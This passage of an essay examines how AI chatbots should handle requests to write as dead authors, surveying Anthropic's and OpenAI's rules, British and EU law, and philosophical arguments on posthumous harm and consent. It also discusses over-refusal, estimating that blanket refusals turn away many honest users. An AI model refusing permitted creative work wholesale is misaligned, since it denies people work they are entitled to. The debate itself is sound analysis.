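AI companies can set rules for cases that the law does not reach. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who uses Claude, the company's chatbot, including through other companies' products. The current version, which took effect on 12 November 2026, forbids users to impersonate real individuals in order "to falsely attribute content or mislead audiences about its origin". It makes an exception for "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction".

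The policy does not mention the dead, but Lewis was a real individual and the rule concerns misleading an audience, so it is most naturally read as covering him, with no limit of 20 years or any other period. The policy does not mention imitation of style either. A serious essay in Arendt's style is not parody or satire, and perhaps not fiction, but if its author labels it honestly, it is not falsely attributed and doesn't need the exception.

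The June 2024 version of Anthropic's policy barred this kind of impersonation only "without consent or legal right", which left room for an estate to authorise new writing in a dead author's name without telling readers. Under the current wording, the estate's permission makes no difference if the audience is misled. This is a better rule for readers, because a fake deceives them just as much when the estate has approved it.

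Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) gathers the company's rules on deceptive campaigns into a new section, added after the company found that propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and news sites. The section prohibits planting material that misrepresents its authorship where search engines or AI systems will find it. A person who spread an invented Hayek quotation across a dozen websites, so that chatbots would later confirm it, would break this rule. Inventing a quotation for a single speech would instead fall under the general ban on disinformation.

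The policy also covers chatbots that speak as a dead author. Any company that offers the public a chatbot built on Claude has to tell users they are talking to an AI, at the start of each session or in the interface. A "talk to Hannah Arendt" app can comply with a single line of text, but users who read it still won't know whether Arendt ever held the opinions the app gives her.

Anthropic can warn users who break the rules, or limit or remove their access. Enforcement is difficult because the false attribution usually happens elsewhere. Anthropic can see a legitimate request for a letter from Screwtape, but not a later Facebook post that attributes the letter to Lewis.

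### Anthropic's rules for the model

Anthropic has also published *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a document on how it wants Claude to behave, which it uses in training. The document distinguishes sincere assertions, which a speaker puts forward as true, from performative ones, which both sides know do not directly express the speaker's own views. Its honesty standards apply only to sincere assertions. If a user asks for a letter by Lewis about smartphones, both sides know that Lewis did not write the result, so Claude is not lying, even though the letter uses "I" as if he had.

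If a user instead asks for a genuine quotation, such as what Hayek said about social experiments, Claude's answer is a sincere assertion, and Anthropic wants Claude to acknowledge uncertainty rather than convey more confidence than it has. An invented quotation presented as real would fail that standard, even if no one meant to deceive.

Anthropic treats whether Claude should help a user deceive someone else as a question about harm, which these honesty standards do not settle. It does not want Claude to produce deceptive essays or help people who are trying to make them, but in most cases it asks Claude to weigh harms against benefits. The considerations include how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it would affect, and whether the user could easily get the same thing elsewhere. Claude must weigh these against the value of creative work and the drawbacks of refusing reasonable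 requests. Anthropic also recognises that people may use creative work as a shield for something harmful.

Claude's response to a request can depend on the user's stated purpose. In Anthropic's example, Claude should explain how to whittle a knife, but not to a user who says he wants to kill his sister with it. By the same logic, Claude should write a poem in Emily Dickinson's manner, but not if the user says he plans to sell it as a newly discovered manuscript. Claude usually can't check what users say about their intentions, but Anthropic holds that a user who lies to get help takes on at least part of the responsibility for any resulting harm.

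Anthropic leaves literary forgery to Claude's judgement, because it is not among the seven things Claude should never do under any instructions, such as helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. Two similar requests could therefore reasonably get different answers.

### OpenAI's revised specification

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which the company revised on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the document is now organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. The company wants models to use good judgement in situations their instructions do not explicitly address.

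These two values could conflict if a user asks for a "lost" letter by Lewis, because the user may intend the deception that would do the harm. Both values support the same response when the user wants an open pastiche.

### The rules side by side

The table compares Anthropic's two documents with the British and European rules. A text can satisfy one rule and break another. For example, an honest pastiche may still need to be marked under the European rules, and a forgery written by a human breaks British law even though the AI Act doesn't apply to it.

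| Rule | What it covers | Does it protect dead authors? | Openly labelled imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 84, United Kingdom (1988) | A false statement, express or implied, of who wrote a work | For 20 years after death | Allowed if the label works on ordinary readers |
| AI Act, marking by providers (from August or December 2026) | Nearly all machine-generated text | Indirectly, since the name on the text is irrelevant | Allowed, but still needs the mark |
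| AI Act, disclosure by deployers (from August 2026) | Generated text on matters of public interest, with an exception for editorial control | Indirectly, as above | Allowed |
| Anthropic's Usage Policy (November 2026) | Impersonating real individuals to mislead an audience | Probably, though it doesn't mention them | Allowed, with parody, satire and fiction named |
| Anthropic's constitution for Claude (January 2026) | Deceptive essays, and help in making them | Yes, if the essay would deceive readers | Generally allowed |

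None of these rules bans imitating a dead author's style. Amazon took a different approach to Friedman's complaint, asking who owned the relevant rights before asking whether the named author had written the book. Asking about ownership suits disputes over copied books, but a reader who finds a fake Woolf essay on sale has no rights in her name to cite.

### How models respond in practice

A published rule is weak evidence of what a model does. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution, and the document does not fully fit some of the company's specialised models.

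No one appears to have published a test of how often chatbots comply, refuse or add a label when a user asks for a text to pass off as a dead author's. Experiments designed for other purposes, such as Alsadhan's with Whitman and Wordsworth, show that models readily write imitations that are not presented as genuine.

The users in these experiments did not say that they planned to deceive anyone, so the results are consistent with all the rules above, but they don't show what would happen if a user did say so. To test this properly, researchers would need to ask a model for the same letter by the same author and change only the stated purpose, which could be a classroom exercise, a sale to a collector, or left out. They would need to include both living and dead authors, since a model might be more careful about Stephen King than about Dickinson, and repeat each prompt many times, because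 the same prompt can produce different replies.

Such a test should also record whether the model puts any label inside the letter, where it is more likely to survive copying, or only in the sentence that introduces the letter.

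## What a model should do when asked to write as a dead author

The law and the companies' rules don't settle how a model should respond to most requests to write as a dead author, so its makers have to decide. The four main positions on the question differ mostly over whom an imitation can wrong.

### Four positions

Some people would not restrict pastiche, because writers learn by imitating, critics use imitation to show how a style works, and nobody owns a manner of writing. The practice is also very old. *Speaking for the Dead* (2026) compares AI voices of the dead that address gathered audiences with ancient pseudepigrapha, writings composed under the names of revered figures, and argues that in both cases a community makes meaningful speech out of the traces a person left. La Bruyère's imitation of Montaigne is a better precedent for pastiche because it came with an explanatory note,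 whereas the ancient forgers Ehrman describes meant readers to believe the false attribution.

Others accept imitation as long as readers know what it is. Alan Clark took roughly this view when he told the court that he was not trying to stop parodies of his diaries. Labeling an imitation accurately avoids deceiving readers and keeps whatever is useful or funny about it.

A stricter position is that imitating an author requires permission. Anna Strasser, one of the philosophers who built the imitation of Daniel Dennett, said in Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher* that it would be "ethically wrong" to build a replica of someone without asking. A University of Cambridge announcement about research on chatbots that simulate the dead describes a fictional service, MaNana, through which people recreate a grandmother who never agreed to it. The argument is that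 people who leave letters or books behind have not agreed to let others write new ones in their name.

The most restrictive position is that a model should refuse, at least when the person died recently. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Vice that she objects to any machine that mimics a specific person, because it can fool readers and harm the person it impersonates. Buben (2025), in *Digital Replacement of the Dead*, discusses the worry that simulations may take the place of the dead in people's lives and treat them disrespectfully. *Digital Doppelgängers, Human Relationships, and Practical Identity* supports the other side with the example of a daughter who talks to a simulation of her dead father and remembers the values he taught her. It also reports the philosopher Cholbi's objection that such simulations are superfluous because photographs, videos and letters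 convey more vividly who the person was. That objection is even stronger for authors, who leave books. But a student who has given up on Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* might still benefit from a conversation about it.

### Readers, the record and the family

A false attribution most obviously harms readers, who give the words an authority that their actual writer never earned. It can also damage the historical record, even if nobody believes the fake at first, because an unlabelled imitation can sit on a website for years until a student, a journalist or a chatbot finds it and repeats it.

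An imitation that deceives nobody can still hurt the author's family. Dakota Digital Academy discusses a simulation of a young woman, Jennifer Ann Crecente, as an example of programmers acting without consulting survivors. Other families want a simulation. *'Digital resurrection' leaves legal, moral questions to the living* (O'Grady, 2026) reports that Stacey Wales's family made an AI-generated courtroom statement that depicted her late brother. The family's approval shows that the statement did not wrong them, but not that a court should give weight to words he never spoke.

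Heirs can't consent on behalf of readers. Their own claim also weakens with time, since nobody alive remembers Kant. But a reader who believes a fake Kant essay is still as badly misled as one who believes a fake Dennett essay.

### Whether anyone can harm the dead

Publishing a bigoted essay under George Orwell's name seems unfair to Orwell as well as to readers, though it is hard to explain how it could be unfair to him, since he died in 1950.

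The American philosopher Joel Feinberg defined harm as the invasion of an interest, and held that people have an interest in something when they stand to gain or lose by it. In "Harm and Self-Interest" (1977) he argued that some interests outlast the person, because a wish is fulfilled by the event wished for, not by the pleasure of hearing about it. Feinberg thought that a libel spread about a man in a distant part of the country damages his interest in his good name even if he never finds out. Suppose an enemy instead waits until the man is dead, then forges documents to prove that he was an adulterer and a plagiarist, and his widow and friends believe them. If ignorance did not protect him from harm while he lived, it is hard to see why it should afterwards. In a passage quoted in *The interests of the dead*, Feinberg compares surviving interests to the debts and claims of an estate.

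Heathwood (2026), in *Posthumous Harm*, sets out the argument in two premises:

1. An event can be bad for someone without affecting their experience.
2. If so, an event that happens after someone's death can be bad for them.

The usual support for the first premise is Thomas Nagel's example of a man whose friends betray him and mock him behind his back, but are so polite to his face that he never suffers from it. Most people think his life is going worse than he believes. Philosophers who hold that only pleasure and pain matter in the end have to disagree.

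The second premise faces an objection that goes back to the Greek philosopher Epicurus. Events after our death happen when we no longer exist. If harm requires someone to suffer it, a forgery published in 2026 comes too late to harm Orwell.

George Pitcher answered that the victim is the person as he was before he died. In *I Owe It to Her*, Franchitti raises the worry that the forgery would then have to affect Orwell back in the 1940s. A defender can reply that a later event may change what is true of an earlier time without causing anything to happen then. The outbreak of war in 1939 made it true that people celebrating peace in 1919 were living between two world wars, but it had no effect on them in 1919. Similarly, the forgery would make it true that the living Orwell's hope for an honest reputation was going to fail. The central disagreement is whether that amounts to harm or is only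 a sad fact about him.

Ernest Partridge thought the dead can't be harmed. Only someone who can gain or lose has a stake in anything, and nothing can now change any moment of a dead person's life. He accepted the awkward consequence that a libel doesn't harm a living man either if it never affects his life. But Heathwood notes that Partridge still believed people could wrong the dead, and lists ways to do so that need not involve harm, such as breaking a promise to them.

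Whatever the answer to this dispute, a model should refuse to write a forgery because it deceives readers. Feinberg's argument also gives no reason to refuse an open pastiche, because an imitation that everyone recognises doesn't change the author's reputation. The dispute matters most for authors who made it clear that they did not want to be imitated. If it is bad for people when their wishes go unfulfilled, even after death, then a labelled pastiche does such an author some harm, though a teacher or a satirist might still have a good enough reason to write it.

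### Daniel Dennett's consent

Dennett gave Strasser and her colleagues permission to fine-tune a model to imitate his writing, but he later denounced artificial people. The researchers promised not to publish the model's answers without his consent and did not let outsiders use it directly. Dennett told Vice that most of the answers were pretty good, and that he would "sign on to" a few of the best. In the same article he called GPT-3 "a sort of automatic plagiarist" and asked for legislation against some uses of such systems.

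In a May 2023 essay for The Atlantic, quoted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he went much further and called for a law against creating "counterfeit people", meaning AI systems that can pass for human beings online. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?* reconstructs his argument. People instinctively treat anything that talks like a person as having beliefs and intentions. Companies and governments can exploit this habit to manipulate them, and people who can no longer tell who is real may stop paying attention altogether. Democracy, which he thinks depends on informed consent, would then fail.

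Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, called Dennett's Atlantic essay "alarmist" and disputed that the consent of the governed must be informed in a democracy. The Philosophical Disquisitions essay suggests that educated people may fear AI partly because it erodes their own advantages. That may be true of some, but it doesn't affect whether Dennett was right. The same essay speculates that the imitation project contributed to Dennett's unease. He was already warning of "very dangerous prospects" when the results came out, so the Atlantic essay looks more like a stronger version of an old worry than a change of mind.

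Dennett's two positions are fairly easy to reconcile. The participants in the experiment knew that only one of the five answers to each question was his, whereas a counterfeit person passes for real. Using a labelled imitation of Dennett in a philosophy class would resemble the experiment he agreed to, while an unlabelled "last essay" would resemble the counterfeit people he condemned.

But his consent doesn't settle what anyone may do now. He gave it for one project and kept a veto over what the researchers published. Since his death in 2024, his heirs could approve a new essay, but they could not know whether he would have signed it. His approval of the model also didn't make its answers his. Its most popular answer about robots with beliefs contradicted his own. In *Limits and risks of GPT-3 applications*, Strasser, Crosby and Schwitzgebel (2022) had already asked how far anyone may present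 such outputs as an author's view, and whether copyright holders should control the models.

Dennett compared counterfeit people to counterfeit money. A reader's comment discussed in the Philosophical Disquisitions essay distinguishes two kinds of false coin: those made of cheap metal and those made by someone with no right to mint them. An answer that Dennett would gladly have signed is like a good coin from an unofficial mint. Its readers get a sound argument but are wrong about who vouches for it.

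### Ward on distorted memory

Labels prevent this mistake about who is speaking but may not prevent a false picture of the author. Helena Ward, a philosopher at Oxford, published "Conversational AIs and Mnemonic Distortion" on 3 November 2026. According to *The Dead Did Not Say That* (SmarterArticles, 2026), Ward argues that a simulation's invented statements can enter a user's memory of the dead person and reshape or, at worst, replace it.

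Ward calls the mechanism "boundary conflation". A simulation may echo something the person wrote, extrapolate from the person's views, or make something up, all in the same voice. Ward compares this to reading a supposedly factual biography of an author one knows well. The familiar parts are correct, so the reader trusts the unfamiliar parts, some of which are invented. Even users who want only a feeling of closeness are at risk, because someone who asks a simulated father about today's news comes away with a belief about what he would have thought. Ward concedes that ordinary memory is also unreliable, and holds that the risk depends on how designers build these systems.

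*Remember You* (Li and Lan, 2026) provides some evidence from interviews with 26 people who had used such simulations. One woman showed a photograph to a chatbot that simulated her grandmother. It replied with a story about a scarf on a windy day, and she could not tell whether she had forgotten the event or the chatbot had invented it. The interviews show that such confusion happens, but not how often. The participants had also chosen to use simulations for at least a month, so the sample probably leaves out people who disliked them early on.

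Ward's argument partly applies to public authors. Few readers of Arendt have memories of her to distort, and most are not grieving. They can also check her books, whereas the granddaughter had nobody left to ask. But many people who share Arendt's supposed remarks have probably read little of her. False ideas about her can also spread more widely than a false memory of a grandmother, which mostly stays within a family. The viral passage on lying has already given many people a slightly wrong idea of what Arendt thought.

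A reader who knows that a machine wrote "Arendt on smartphones" can still believe afterward that Arendt would have hated smartphones. When an imitation expresses opinions, readers need to know which of them the author actually held, as well as who wrote it.

### Six requests

The table shows how the four positions, applied strictly, give different answers to particular requests. An author counts as recently dead for 20 years after death, the period British law uses for false attribution.

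| Request | Pastiche is free | Only with a label | Only with consent | Refuse the recently dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sonnet in Emily Dickinson's manner | Write it | Write it, labelled | Nobody to ask | Write it |
| A fictional letter by Arendt for a novel | Write it | Write it, since the novel serves as a label | Ask her estate | Write it |
| Kant answering a student's questions | Write it | Write it, labelled | Nobody to ask | Write it |
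| A "newly found" Orwell essay backing a candidate | Refuse, because it is forgery | Refuse | Write it if the estate agrees | Write it |
| A real Camus quotation that the model can't recall | No answer | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| Removing the label from an imitation | Remove it | Refuse | Remove it if the heirs agree | No answer |

Requiring consent works badly as a general rule. It blocks the harmless sonnet because there is no one to ask, and it would let Orwell's estate license a deception of voters. A rule based only on the date of death would also allow the Orwell essay. Requiring a label gives the most sensible results overall, but it is too strict about the last request and doesn't help with the Camus request.

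### Where the label goes

A model asked for a sonnet in the style of Emily Dickinson should write it. It could mention that she worked mostly in short, hymn-like stanzas, so a sonnet will sound less like her than the user may expect. The model should label the poem as an imitation in its title, for example "After Emily Dickinson", because people are more likely to copy the label with the poem if it is there.

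In the Arendt case, readers can tell from the novel that the letter is invented, and a label in the middle of a chapter would spoil the fiction. But lines from fiction do get quoted as real, as happened with the false Lewis quotations from *Shadowlands*. So the model could offer to draft a note for the end of the book, and it should tell the novelist if any sentence in the letter is really Arendt's.

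Labels help even though anyone can delete them, as La Bruyère's editors did with his, without meaning any harm. Many false attributions are accidents, and a title that stays with the text prevents some of them. Someone who deletes "After Emily Dickinson" before selling the poem has to do so deliberately, which makes it harder to plead ignorance later.

People disagree about what a model should do when a user asks it to remove the label marking a text as an imitation and gives no reason. Refusing protects almost nobody, since the user can easily delete the line, and there are many innocent reasons to want a clean copy, such as a classroom guessing game or a book with its own credits page. But if a model always complies, the label becomes meaningless. The better default seems to be to remove it and briefly remind the user to credit the text as an imitation if they share it. If the user has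 mentioned a collector who will believe the poem is genuine, the model should refuse, because removing the label would help with the fraud.

### Real words and invented ones

Strasser and her colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on Kant's writing before they turned to Dennett, and a model that answers questions as Kant could be a good teaching tool. The danger, which Ward describes, is that its answers will sound equally like Kant whether they come from his writing or the model has extrapolated them. If a student asks whether it is ever right to lie, the model can draw on an essay of 1797 in which Kant argued that it is wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding. If the student asks about self-driving cars, the model has to extrapolate.

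The model should therefore cite the work when it reports Kant's views, and tell the student which claims are guesses. It could do this in a line after each answer, outside Kant's voice. *Generative Ghosts* (2024) distinguishes systems that produce new content from those that only repeat what a person produced while alive. A model limited to Kant's own passages would not invent views for him, but it could not discuss the cars. Whether the model should write as "I" is open to dispute. The first person is livelier and may lead a student to read more, but it makes the guesses more convincing, so a cautious teacher might prefer a model that describes Kant's views in the third person.

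A user who asks for a quotation from Albert Camus wants to know what he wrote, so nothing the model composes can be a correct answer. If the model can't recall the sentence, it should tell the user so, give the gist as a paraphrase, and name the likely book if it has good grounds. Camus wrote in French, so the user should look for the French wording. A model that can search should find the passage before quoting it.

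The same rule covers page numbers, letter dates and archive references, which persuade readers because few people check them. A novelist may reasonably want an invented letter to have an invented address, but the model should avoid citing a real archive with a plausible box number, which could send a librarian looking for a letter that never existed.

### When the deception is evident

The Orwell request is the clearest case for refusal. Calling the essay "newly found" presents it to voters as genuine, and the endorsement works only if they believe that. The model can instead offer an openly labelled column on what Orwell might have thought of the candidate, or real passages about politics from his essays, such as "Why I Write". It should still consider whether the user wants satire. A piece in which Orwell returns from the dead to praise a parish councillor's record on drains would fool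 nobody and is fine to write.

Refusals can also burden honest users, who are surely the great majority. Suppose that 1,000 people ask a model to write as a dead author, and that 10 of them mean to deceive someone. A model that refuses everyone turns away 990 honest people to stop those 10. If it instead refuses only when the user's own words reveal a deception, it might stop 4 of the 10 and turn away 2 honest people who worded their requests badly. That is one honest person turned away for every two deceivers stopped, compared with 99 for every deceiver when the model refuses everyone. These numbers are invented, but the difference would remain large under most plausible assumptions. The other 6 deceivers would still get their text, probably because they didn't mention their plans. Questioning every user closely would annoy the 990 honest people and teach those 6 to lie about their purpose.

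A harder objection is that users of freely downloadable models can remove any norm by further training. A determined forger will use such a model, and readers then have to rely on provenance. But someone who wants a comforting letter from Lewis for a church newsletter will probably use an ordinary chatbot and accept its defaults, which can therefore prevent many accidental misattributions.

If a user can get the Orwell essay from another model in a minute, refusing to write it may not reduce the number of fakes. Some people conclude that refusing is pointless, while others think that helping with a fraud is wrong even if someone else would have helped instead. The second view seems more persuasive when the deception is evident, because refusing then sacrifices nothing of value. In doubtful cases, the availability of other tools is a reason to write the text with a label, since a refusal would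 disappoint an honest user and barely inconvenience a dishonest one.

The recently dead remain the most disputed case. A complete ban on imitating them would rule out a labelled parody of a politician who died last year, which many readers would regard as fair comment. But the family's grief is not the only reason for extra care. A "last essay" by Dennett is easier to believe than a new one by Kant, because unpublished work often appears soon after a writer's death. A flag from an AI-text detector would also not rule Dennett out as the author. For a writer like him, a model could reasonably require a label inside the text, even if it would not for Dickinson, and follow any wishes the writer left about imitation. How long that extra care should last is partly arbitrary, and 20 years is as defensible as any other figure.
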